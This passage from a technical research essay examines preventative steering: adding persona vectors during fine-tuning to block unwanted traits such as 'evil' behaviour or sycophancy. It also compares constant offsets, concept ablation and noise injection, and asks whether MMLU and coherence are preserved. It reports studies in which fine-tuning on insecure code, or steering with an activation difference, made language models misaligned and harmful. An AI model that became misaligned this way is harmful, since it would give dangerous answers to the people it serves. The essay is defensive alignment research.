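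These percentages are less impressive than they look. On the same tasks, each input's change had an average cosine of 0.91 with the mean change, but an adapter with random weights already gave 0.84. Prompts from one task are similar, so their activations presumably share a large average, and almost any matrix will map them to similar vectors. This may also partly explain the near-parallel outputs that Wang and colleagues found.

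It is more informative to delete one part of the adapter's output and see how much of the improvement remains:

| What the adapter taught | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits (language, persona, format) | 88% | 33% |
| Simple rules (copy the input, return its last word) | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings (a cipher, a lookup table) | 74% | 26% |

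For traits, the constant part of the update is nearly sufficient, and the model depends heavily on it. On the tasks, either the constant part or the rest of the update can produce most of the gain alone, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved even more of the gain (84% and 75%). An offset that cancelled the constant part of a task update might therefore still let the model learn the task through the rest of the update.

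The constant part's share of an update is a poor measure of its importance. When Gröger and colleagues trained full matrices instead of low-rank ones (LoRA), the constant part rose from 90% to 95% of what the update added, but by itself it preserved only 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% under LoRA.

They also trained constant vectors, one per layer, with every weight frozen. This gave an average accuracy of 0.746 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. They argue that the model could already do these tasks and only needed to be shifted into the right state. Early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B support this. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but constant vectors managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two did about equally well.

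Results on mathematical reasoning are similar. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched full training in most settings, and that LoRA closed the remaining gaps. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors at all layers could match fully trained models. A single-layer vector did as well as the full set only at some layers, and only when the model always chose its most probable token. Grant and colleagues add their offset at one layer, so it may not be able to replace all of a constant shift even when there is one.

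### Finding the right constant

Persona vectors are computed as a difference of averages, which may not be close to the constant shift that training would produce. Gröger and colleagues compared their trained vectors with three kinds of extracted vector, one of them a difference of means. On traits, the trained vectors scored 0.45 for how well the model adopted the behaviour, and the best extracted vectors scored 0.20. This gap suggests that a persona vector can differ substantially from the trained shift, although a vector that induces a behaviour only weakly can still protect the model, as the "pirate" vector did.

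The same pattern is clearer in the diffusion transformers that Meral and colleagues studied, which generate images or video by removing noise in steps. Reinforcement learning can train these models to, for example, render legible text. The researchers froze the original model and fitted constant vectors so that its predictions matched those of the trained version. On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement in reward. Using the average change in activations instead, which requires no fitting, recovered 12–79%. On text rendering, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to that average retained 96% of their gain, so little of the gain depended on the average's direction.

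The fitted vectors worked less well when supervised training taught the model a subject it could not already draw. For six fictional people, they recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. The contrast between eliciting an ability and adding content resembles the one in OLMo, though image models are a different kind of system.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that adding an average difference in activations was enough to make language models harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations at a few middle layers, while it read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. On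 a benchmark of harmful requests, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0% for the original model, 19.8% for the fine-tuned one and 23.3% for the steered one. The steered version was also the most harmful of the three for each of the five other models they tested.

Multiplying the vector by three matters because, in a separate series of runs, the vector produced only 0.3% harmful answers at its natural size and 37.4% at 2.5 times that size. At five times, the model became incoherent. The average shift evidently contains a direction that makes the model misaligned, since vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. But adding the shift doesn't reproduce the fine-tuned model. The steered model put far less unrequested code into its harmful answers, and in Llama-3.1-8B steering produced harmful answers to 20.5% of requests, compared with 0.6% after fine-tuning.

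### The shift on unrelated text

Most of these measurements average over inputs from the training task, but an account of forgetting also has to cover other inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they amplified this difference and added it to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the model answered even a request for a joke about a physicist with something like a cake recipe. A language model given access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without them, it did so in 39% of cases, even though it could ask the models ten times as many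 questions.

They then tested whether the shift matters by resetting the activation along this one direction to its value in the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so the constant shift had been making those models slightly worse at predicting unrelated text. Web text loss rose a little in the third, Gemma 3 1B, but resetting arbitrary directions in that model had a similar effect.

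This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that a constant shift causes some of the damage from fine-tuning. Whether an offset could prevent that damage also depends on how large the shift is on unrelated text compared with the training data. If the shift is smaller on unrelated text, an offset that cancels it on the training data would overshoot on unrelated text, unless the weights' response to the offset were also weaker there.

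Minder and colleagues think that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always preparing for baking, and nothing in the data penalizes this unless ordinary web text is mixed in. Adding one web text for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially, and with two for every one, steering with the activation difference had almost no effect. Llama 3.2 1B lost the traces with the smallest amount of web text but also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models. Broad chat training left little or no trace, which suggests that the shift an offset could replace is largest when the data are narrow and unmixed.

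### What a vector cannot express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse a simplified layer that outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the input carried forward and F(x) the features that the layer computes. Fine-tuning W₂ can reweight the features but must leave x as it is. Steering after the layer, in their sense, multiplies the whole output by a matrix I + δh, so it has to treat x and the features alike. Their proposition is that using both,

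(I + δh)(x + (W₂ + δW)F(x))

can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x), which neither can do alone. In one dimension, fine-tuning gives x + αF(x), steering gives β(x + F(x)), and the two together can set both coefficients freely.

This kind of steering depends on the input, so it is more powerful than an activation offset. A fixed vector gives x + W₂F(x) + v and cannot change either coefficient at that layer. Adila and colleagues tested single vectors in four models and found average accuracy between 1.7 and 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Their input-dependent version came within 0.9 points. For Qwen3 4B, the largest gap was on ListOps, a test of long nested list operations, where the vectors reached 65.3% and full fine-tuning reached 77.1%.

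Training both updates together hardly helped at first. Early in training, both respond to the same remaining error, and if the layer's features and its output distinguish the examples in similar ways, both learn the same directions. Adila and colleagues observed this overlap in a Llama model, then forced the two updates into perpendicular subspaces. Across nine combinations of model and task, this version was the best method in three, tied for best in two and was not the best in four. Its clearest gains were about half a point, on school mathematics.

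The disappointing first result is mildly encouraging for preventative steering. If activation changes and weight changes both correct the same error, supplying one leaves less error for the other to correct. But the activation updates in that experiment were learned, whereas a persona vector is fixed in advance and may not correct the error at all.

### Which fine-tuning runs an offset could relieve

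None of these studies sorted training runs by whether an offset would help, so what follows is inference. An offset should help most when nearly every training example shares an unwanted style, persona or narrow habit that the model could already produce. Without the offset, the weights would learn much the same shift across all those examples, and a fixed vector can supply that shift instead.

Ideally, the wanted behaviour is not also a constant shift, because an offset that overlaps with that behaviour would suppress it along with the side effect. This may be why the "evil" vector interfered with learning to write in capitals. A set of varied, correct medical answers in a hostile tone would be a more promising case, because only the tone is constant.

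A fixed offset is poorly suited to supplying new facts or procedures. Constant vectors can store a little new information, since Gröger and colleagues found that trained vectors matched LoRA even on the cipher and the lookup table. But a persona vector computed before training contains nothing about the facts the model will be trained on, so the weights still have to learn them, which may cause forgetting.

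Even then, an offset might prevent the general bias toward the training topic that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text. The developer would need a vector for the topic rather than a persona vector, perhaps from a short trial run of the same fine-tuning, and would have to check that adding it didn't also stop the model from learning the facts.

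## Do general capabilities survive better when a vector is added?

The main evidence that general capabilities survive better with an added vector is a reply in an online discussion. A reader had guessed that adding a harmful vector while training on good data would damage a model. Runjin Chen, one of the developers of persona vectors, replied with a preliminary experiment that trained two models on medical questions with correct answers, one normally and one with an "evil" vector added at a coefficient of 3.0. The same coefficient had completely prevented evil behaviour when the medical answers contained mistakes.

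| Model | MMLU | Mistakes in medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 12% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning with the "evil" vector | 72.3% | 4% |

Ordinary training lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points, and training with the vector avoided nearly all of that loss. The model trained with the vector also learned the task as well as the model trained without it, at least by this measure of mistakes.

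People could take these numbers as support for three claims. The first is that adding a vector does no harm, which a developer can check by comparing models trained with and without it. The second is that a vector can prevent a loss. Checking this also requires the score before training, to see whether ordinary training lowers it. The third is that a vector prevents the loss by limiting representation drift, which no test score can show. Chen's experiment supports the second claim, on one data set and in what appears to be one run each with and without the vector.

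The gap of 3.5 points is probably too large to come from the choice of test questions. In later work with Andy Arditi, Chen used MMLU's validation set, which has about 1,500 questions. If the preliminary experiment used it too, the steered model answered about 50 more questions correctly. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,500), or 1.2 percentage points. Much of that error cancels in the gap between two models' scores when both answer the same questions.

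Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which tests ways of rewriting fine-tuning data to reduce hallucination, found that one of its methods scored 2.3 points below standard fine-tuning on school mathematics and 3.2 points below on following instructions. The competing methods differed from one another by at least as much. The study attributes the mathematics gap to chance differences in training, because the errors were ordinary slips in reasoning. MMLU scores may vary less, because the model only has to pick an option, but one pair of runs can't show whether 68.8 was typical of ordinary training or unlucky.

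The equal rates of medical mistakes are also weak evidence that both models learned equally. The original model already got 88% of the answers right, and both fine-tuned models may have reached the 4% mistake rate well before training ended. If the vector slowed all learning, the steered model could have reached that rate while changing less, and a shorter run without the vector might have preserved the MMLU score too. Scores from several points during training would show whether this happened.

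It isn't clear why an "evil" vector would help here. Correct medical answers contain no evil for it to cancel, and in the linear example, if a vector is unrelated to the shift that the data require, it only adds a new displacement. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from slower learning or from how the vector changes the gradient in other directions.

### More vectors, data and models

Chen and Arditi report a fuller version of this experiment in a follow-up post. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical answers with mistakes, on correct medical answers, and on answers the model wrote itself. For each data set, they added the vectors at every layer with a range of coefficients and measured evil, sycophancy, hallucination and MMLU.

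Chen and Arditi describe the effect on MMLU as negligible and conclude that steering is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least as MMLU measures it. This supports only the claim that steering does no harm, which is weaker than Chen's earlier result. The experiment again combined correct medical answers with an "evil" vector and is the closest thing to a replication, but the post reports no benefit. If ordinary training had again lowered MMLU by 3.6 points and the vector had restored them, the score would have risen noticeably with the coefficient, and one would expect a post about the side effects of steering to mention that. Perhaps they consider 3.5 points negligible, or perhaps the ordinary run did better the second time.

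Training on the model's own answers can show whether adding a vector harms capabilities, but it can show little about whether the vector protects them, because such training is unlikely to cause much forgetting. The vectors that nearly eliminated sycophancy and hallucination on these data barely affected MMLU scores, so a vector can change a model's behaviour considerably with little effect on its score.

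Tang and colleagues ran many more comparisons. They fine-tuned three models on each of two data sets, one that teaches sycophancy and one that teaches hallucination, adding the matching vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. This produced 78 fine-tuned models. The table gives each original model's range of MMLU scores across both data sets.

| Model | Lowest MMLU | Highest MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.6% | 70.3% |
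| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.7% | 76.2% |

With the model and data fixed, changing the steering strength moved MMLU by at most 2.1 points, with no clear gain at higher strengths. Each score comes from a single run, but 78 runs without an obvious drop are good evidence that moderate steering does not damage the capabilities MMLU measures.

They also give a rough idea of the noise. All 26 models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored within 0.7 points of one another, despite the different data and strengths. Chen's gap is five times as wide, so chance would be unlikely to explain it if Chen's runs were about as noisy. The vectors in Tang and colleagues' experiment may have made little difference because ordinary training had done little damage. We can't tell, because they report no MMLU scores for the models before fine-tuning, and even their c = 0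 models had been fine-tuned. Scores from other studies are a poor substitute because MMLU results depend on prompt wording and scoring method.

The Llama results offer an indirect hint. The scores span 4.9 points overall but at most 2.1 among models trained on the same data set, so every model trained on one data set must have scored at least 0.7 points below every model trained on the other. If the lower-scoring models forgot something, no vector strength between 0 and 3 brought them back to the level of the higher-scoring models. But the higher-scoring models may instead have gained a little from their training.

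The vectors in these runs were also too weak to prevent hallucination effectively. Even at c = 3, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above in every model. The vectors did have effects, most visibly on the models' refusal of harmful requests, but we can't tell from this experiment what happens to MMLU scores at strengths that would prevent hallucination.

### A thousand new facts

Chen and Arditi also gave the model more to learn by training it on facts from after its original training data. Such facts are as new to the model as invented ones, so training on them might also increase its tendency to make things up. This experiment tested whether a "hallucination" vector could prevent that side effect while still letting the model learn the facts.

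They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each one as 20 short conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 20,000 conversations and tested each fact with a question that was not in the training data. To measure hallucination, they asked 20 other questions ten times each, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

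They compared preventative steering with inference-time steering of the normally fine-tuned model, using the same "hallucination" vector. The table shows each method at the coefficient that returned the hallucination score to about 20, its level before training.

| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
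| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% |

The original model got a few of the facts right because they were predictable from earlier events. Preventative steering kept 84% of ordinary training's gain over that baseline, while inference-time steering kept 36%. Inference-time steering also substantially reduced MMLU accuracy, whereas preventative steering preserved it at every coefficient tested.

Much of this contrast comes from the damage that inference-time steering does to a model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that MMLU accuracy inevitably falls as the strength of an "evil" vector grows. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), automatic feature steering reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 64.1% to 46.3% and that of a 70-billion-parameter one from 85.5% to 73.4%, while prompting the models for the desired behaviour did not reduce accuracy.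 Preventative steering avoids this damage because the vector is removed before anyone tests or uses the model. This is a good reason to prefer it to inference-time steering, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with a vector forgets less than one trained without.

The baseline for preventative steering is ordinary fine-tuning (c = 0). If MMLU accuracy stays level as c increases from 0, adding the vector neither lowered accuracy nor recovered any that fine-tuning had lost. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on 20,000 conversations about recent events caused little damage that MMLU could detect.

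However, the steered model learned about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts than the ordinary one. Stopping ordinary training earlier might achieve a similar tradeoff, with fewer new facts learned but less hallucination. The experiment doesn't include that comparison, so we don't know how much of the benefit requires a vector.

### Coherence after training

The best evidence that a vector prevents damage comes from coherence, a language model's rating of whether an answer is well formed and fits the question. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* reports coherence for models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. Before training, 1.1% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 19.0%, while fine-tuning with an "evil" vector at a coefficient of 5 raised it to only 3.4%. The steered model stayed more coherent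 while still learning from the data, since 51.3% of its coding answers contained flawed code, compared with 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Across the code data set and three similar ones, on legal, medical and security questions, the average share of incoherent answers fell from 18.1% to 4.1%. But on those three, the steered model learned much less of the flawed behaviour in the training data. The code result is therefore the most convincing of the four, though it comes from a single run.

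Training on correct code also made 10.7% of general answers incoherent. Repeating that run with a vector would have been a good test of whether steering protects a model from damage by harmless data, but the study did not do this. Tang and colleagues found that coherence stayed flat or rose slightly as the coefficient increased, so the vector at least did no harm there either.

Coherence improves partly because the model learns less. Grant and colleagues rated coherence in their experiment with evil answers in capital letters, where the share of capitals measures how well the model learned the harmless part of the data. The figures below come from their main set of test questions, so they differ slightly from the held-out results given earlier.

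| Strength of "evil" vector | Evil score | Coherence | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 80.3 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 78.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 82.6 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 86.8 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 90.5 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 89.3 | 11.0% |

At strengths of 1 and 1.5, the model learned most of the harmless style of writing in capitals but was no more coherent than without a vector. Coherence improved substantially only at strengths of 3 and above, but there the model hardly learned to write in capitals, and a model that learns little from bad data will naturally stay coherent.

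The ratings also depend on which model gives them. Grant and colleagues had two models rate the coherence of the same answers from their "evil" experiments. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.8% of the answers below 50, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.1% below 50. Comparisons within one study are reasonable, but a score of 90 in one paper may not mean the same as 90 in another.

### What MMLU leaves out

An MMLU score can change little even when a model has lost an important ability. Many evaluations don't require the model to write anything. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. A model could get worse at planning a long answer or keeping to a requested format and still give the right option the highest probability. The study also uses IFEval, which has the model write answers and uses a program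 to check whether they follow the prompt's instructions.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined popular models that other people had fine-tuned for mathematics. These models averaged 52.7% on IFEval, compared with 71.3% for the models they came from. A test of general knowledge might not have revealed that loss, and none of the experiments on persona vectors and MMLU described above also tested instruction following.

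MMLU is also a weak test of skills that take many steps. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) tests retained abilities with 164 programming problems, where the model's code must pass hidden tests, and 1,319 school mathematics problems, where only the final answer counts. One early mistake can make either kind of answer wrong. Running similar tests before and after preventative steering would measure its effect on reasoning and coding better than another MMLU score.

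A fall in MMLU can also have more than one cause. Chen's ordinary model may have lost medical or historical knowledge, or training on full-length medical answers may have made it worse at giving a single letter. The second problem would probably be easy to reverse. *Stick to What You Know* similarly traced its 3.2-point drop in following instructions to refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts and did about as well as the standard model on the rest. Preventative steering can change how often a model refuses, so any test that requires written answers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

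With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 72.4% is 47.4 points above chance. Chen's ordinary model lost 3.6 of these points, or about 8%. Fine-tuning can cause far larger losses. In *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), LoRA training on mathematics cut average scores on three general question-answering tests from 59.1% to 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 64.4% to 37.0% for Mistral-7B. An offset that avoids a loss of 3.6 points may do little against a loss of 15 or 27. Mathematics data also lack the uniform bad persona that an "evil" vector can cancel.

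### Reasoning, code and larger models

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether vectors added during fine-tuning improve mathematics, programming and multi-step question answering. (The lead author is Tiejin Chen, not Runjin Chen.) They did not use persona vectors. For each training question, they took the average activation on the reference answer, subtracted the average activation on the model's own answer, and averaged the differences over all questions:

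v = average over questions of (activation on reference answer − activation on the model's own answer)

During LoRA training, the researchers added half of this vector at a middle layer, only at the answer tokens, and left it out at test time. Across four models and four data sets, this beat ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of the 16 combinations, did worse in three and tied in one. The average gain was 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was on school mathematics with the smallest model, where accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.9%. When they replaced the vectors with random noise, accuracy fell to 54.8%, so the gain depended on the direction.

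The models were trained and tested on the same kind of task, so this experiment measures learning rather than forgetting. To measure forgetting, one could train the same models on mathematics and test them on programming, and vice versa. Some of the gain might still come from avoiding damage to abilities the models already had. An instruction-tuned model can already solve many school mathematics problems, and training it to imitate someone else's solutions may disrupt how it solves them. Consistent with this, the benefit was larger when the reference answers differed more from the model's own, and it reached 12% when the reference answers came from a model that writes out long reasoning.

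A vector of this kind also fits the linear example better than an "evil" vector used with correct medical answers. It points from the model's current activations toward those of the training answers, so it should overlap strongly with d, the shift the data require. If v were exactly d, adding half of it during training would leave the deployed model with only half of that shift. Accuracy still rose in most cases, perhaps because much of the average difference between the two sets of answers was wording or style, which the model did not need to learn. Measuring forgetting with these vectors would be a fairer test of offsets in general than another run with the "evil" vector.

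We know little about larger models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used preventative steering at a coefficient of 5 in nine setups, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. It measured unwanted traits, coherence and wanted traits such as answering in French. These measurements show whether a model can still learn useful behavior while being steered, but not whether it keeps older knowledge. Like Grant and colleagues and *In-Training Defenses*, it trained only LoRA adapters. None of these experiments tests whether a steered model can still work with long documents.

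### Does the vector limit drift?

None of the experiments with MMLU scores reports how far the model's activations moved, so they can't show that a vector preserves ability by limiting drift. The most relevant measurement comes from Grant and colleagues, who did not report MMLU. They found more drift along the "evil" direction with the vector than without it, although total drift could still have been smaller. Even smaller total drift would not be enough to explain a higher MMLU score, because how far a model drifts often doesn't match how much it forgets.

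The experiments also lack a random-vector control for MMLU. Grant and colleagues used random vectors only to show that protection against a trait depends on the vector's direction. If a random vector of the same length had preserved MMLU scores in Chen's experiment, the benefit would have nothing to do with the evil direction, and slower learning or some general effect of disturbing the activations during training would be a better explanation.

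A more decisive experiment would repeat Chen's medical run with no vector, with the "evil" vector, with a random vector of the same length, and with no vector but a lower learning rate, chosen so that the model learns the medical task as well as the steered one. Repeating each condition five times would show how much scores vary by chance. The researchers would test each model on MMLU, IFEval and a programming test, and measure its full activation drift on the test questions, to see which capabilities each treatment preserves and whether models that drift less preserve more. Grant and colleagues trained on 4,681 examples in about 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so training all 20 models on a similar amount of data would take about five hours.

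## Do ablation and random noise during training work the same way?

If any disturbance of the activations during training protected general ability, the direction of the offset would not matter. Concept ablation and noise injection also change activations only during training. Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one, and noise injection adds a new random vector at every step. The three methods affect the weights differently, and only noise amounts to adding a penalty to the loss.

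### Training without a concept

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) presented an early version of Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. The developers' post, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describes the later version.

The developer first looks for directions that represent the unwanted concept. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and find the directions along which these differences vary most (principal component analysis). Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In both cases, someone reads the texts that score highest on each direction and picks the directions that seem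 to represent the concept. Both methods need only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, with no examples of the bad behaviour.

The developer then fine-tunes the model with those directions projected out. For a single direction u of length one, the layer passes on

h′ = h − (u·h)u

so the activation has no component along u. By the chain rule, the gradient g that flows back to earlier layers loses its component too:

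g′ = g − (u·g)u

After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model as usual.

In the linear example, projecting out the trait axis makes the loss independent of the trait, so training ends at (4, 0), with all the skill and none of the trait. The best offset, (0, 3), gave the same result, but choosing it required knowing the size of the side effect as well as its direction. However, ablation would not remove a trait that the model already had, because training doesn't move the weights along the ablated axis.

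The developers tested CAFT on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. With directions from principal component analysis, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, while both models still learned to write insecure code. To check whether CAFT had simply slowed learning, the developers trained other models on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of code vulnerability. Hand-picked directions also worked better than random ones or those ranked highest automatically.

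Casademunt and colleagues also tested CAFT on tasks where a misleading cue was present in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but the right answer always matched the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In another, each prompt contained two questions with two sets of answers, and the model had to learn which question to ignore. On test questions where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. In the early version, they eliminated the gender cue's effect completely and succeeded in 10 of 16 settings of the two-question task. CAFT failed to separate questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, and they had trouble finding distinct directions for the two.

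A fixed offset would be a poor fit for the pronoun task because the stereotype favors "he" in some sentences and "she" in others, and no single vector can supply both. Ablation removes the information in either case.

These results show that a model can learn a task without a particular concept. They don't show that it retains more of its earlier capabilities, because none of them measures general ability.

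### Why removing and adding can have the same effect

Preventative steering and CAFT both reduce misalignment, which is puzzling if removing a direction is the opposite of adding it.

A reader of the post pointed out that it need not be. The residual stream has no natural zero point, so setting a component to zero can increase it. Let m be the average of u·h over the training data. Ablation then changes the activation by

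−(u·h)u = −m·u − (u·h − m)u

Ablating a direction u adds a fixed offset, −m·u, where m is the activations' average projection onto u, and removes the variation around that average. If m is negative, the offset points along u, toward the concept the developer wanted to remove. This could easily happen with a persona vector. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the original model's average projection onto the "evil" direction was about −23. Setting the projection to zero would move the activations about 23 units toward evil on average, four times as far as ordinary fine-tuning moved them.

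Ablating a direction in a finished model can have a similarly unexpected result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but ablating one taken from a version trained on insecure code increased it. The study concludes that different training data produce different misalignment directions. Setting the component along the ablated direction to zero could also have contributed by shifting the model toward misalignment.

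One of CAFT's developers answered the reader by separating the method's two effects. The developers tested the change in activations alone by subtracting the projection in the forward pass and letting the gradient through unchanged. They tested the change in gradients alone by leaving the forward pass as it was and removing the gradient's component along the chosen directions. These two models are labeled A and B in the table. The developers later also trained with a constant vector based on the average projection.

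| Change during training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | slightly weaker than full CAFT | no reduction in misalignment |
| Gradients only | did not work | most of CAFT's effect |
| Constant vector that worked | −m·u, the same push as ablation | +m·u, the opposite push |

The linear example can explain the first row. Suppose the model's trait coordinate starts at m, so the data fit best at m + 3. Ablation sets the coordinate to 0 in the forward pass, and if the gradient still gets through, it pushes the weights in the direction of m + 3. This push is −7 (away from the trait) when m = −10, and +13 (toward the trait) when m = +10. It never weakens, because the forward pass erases whatever the weights do along that axis, though in a real model other layers would eventually adapt. Model A behaves like the case with negative m and model B like the case with positive m,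 and the constant vectors that worked have the signs this predicts.

So in model A, removing the directions seems to have worked partly as preventative steering. The constant vectors had to be three to five times the average projection to come close to CAFT's full effect, so the variation around the average probably matters too. The evidence is thin because it covers only two models and the results were reported in a comment thread.

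It is less clear why changing only the gradients failed in model A. The developer suggests that later layers may have learned to respond more strongly to the ablated directions, or that the model may have learned other misaligned directions. The second suggestion fits Grant and colleagues' finding that an undefended model became just as evil when they deleted the gradient along the "evil" vector. In model B, perhaps no other direction was easy enough to learn.

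### Noise as a penalty on curvature

To compare an offset with noise, suppose that training adds a small vector ξ to an activation h. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and H the matrix of second derivatives, then to second order

L(h + ξ) ≈ L(h) + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

With noise, the training program draws a new ξ each time. Suppose that its coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Then g·ξ averages to zero, and so do the products of different coordinates in the last term. Only the squares remain, each with average σ²:

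average loss ≈ L(h) + ½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the axes. For a fixed offset c·v there is nothing to average, so the first-order term stays:

L(h + c·v) ≈ L(h) + c g·v + ½c² vᵀHv

Both methods therefore add a curvature term. If v is a random direction and the offset has the same typical length as the noise, the two curvature terms are equal on average. The methods differ in the offset's additional term, c g·v, which depends on the gradient along v.

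In the linear example, let w now stand for the shift along the trait axis alone. With an offset of length c, the loss along that axis is

(w − 3 + c)² = (w − 3)² + 2c(w − 3) + c²

The middle term, which is first-order, gets smaller as w decreases, so it moves the endpoint of training from 3 to 3 − c. The last term is constant and has no effect. With noise, the average loss is (w − 3)² + σ², so training still ends at 3 and the trait is unaffected in this example, however strong the noise is.

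Noise affects training only where the weights control the curvature. Suppose that a later layer multiplies the activation by a weight a and the target is y. The average loss is then

(ah − y)² + σ²a²

which includes a penalty on the size of a. As *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes, adding noise to the inputs of a linear regression is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights. This pulls the weights toward zero, not toward their values before fine-tuning.

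*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that adding small noise to a neural network's inputs during training penalizes the squared slope of the output with respect to the input, which favours functions that change slowly. An earlier derivation had left another term in the penalty that could be negative, which made it unsuitable for training. Bishop showed that this term vanishes, to the order considered, at the minimum of the total loss, because the network's output there is close to the average target. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts et al., 2020) extends the analysis to noise on hidden activations. Small networks trained with the penalty it derives had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with the noise itself.

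Camuto and colleagues leave out terms whose sign changes from batch to batch, because they do not give training a constant objective. The offset's first-order term has this problem, since the sign of g·v depends on the data and the current weights. The offset strengths that protect best are also too large for a second-order approximation to be reliable.

To see which term matters in preventative steering, training could add +c·v to a random half of the batches and −c·v to the other half. The first-order terms would roughly cancel, leaving the curvature term. If the model still kept its MMLU score, the benefit would not depend on pushing the activations in one direction.

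Grant and colleagues did not test this with their random vector, because they drew it once and added the same vector throughout training. It was therefore a fixed offset in an arbitrary direction, which training could adjust the weights to cancel. The model trained with it still reached 98% of the evil score of the model trained without a defence.

### Does noise preserve ability?

Even if noise makes a model less sensitive, it may do so in the wrong place. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate forgetting as

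increase in old loss ≈ ½‖Δ‖² κ

where Δ is the change in the weights and κ the curvature of the old loss along that change. Noise on activations during fine-tuning penalizes the curvature of the new loss, with respect to activations. A model could become less sensitive on medical questions and still forget history.

Watts and colleagues made the pretraining loss less sensitive to weight changes by training models to keep it low under worst-case changes. When they later fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a normally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. Flattening the pretraining loss can evidently protect old abilities, but adding noise while training only on new data flattens the loss on the new data instead.

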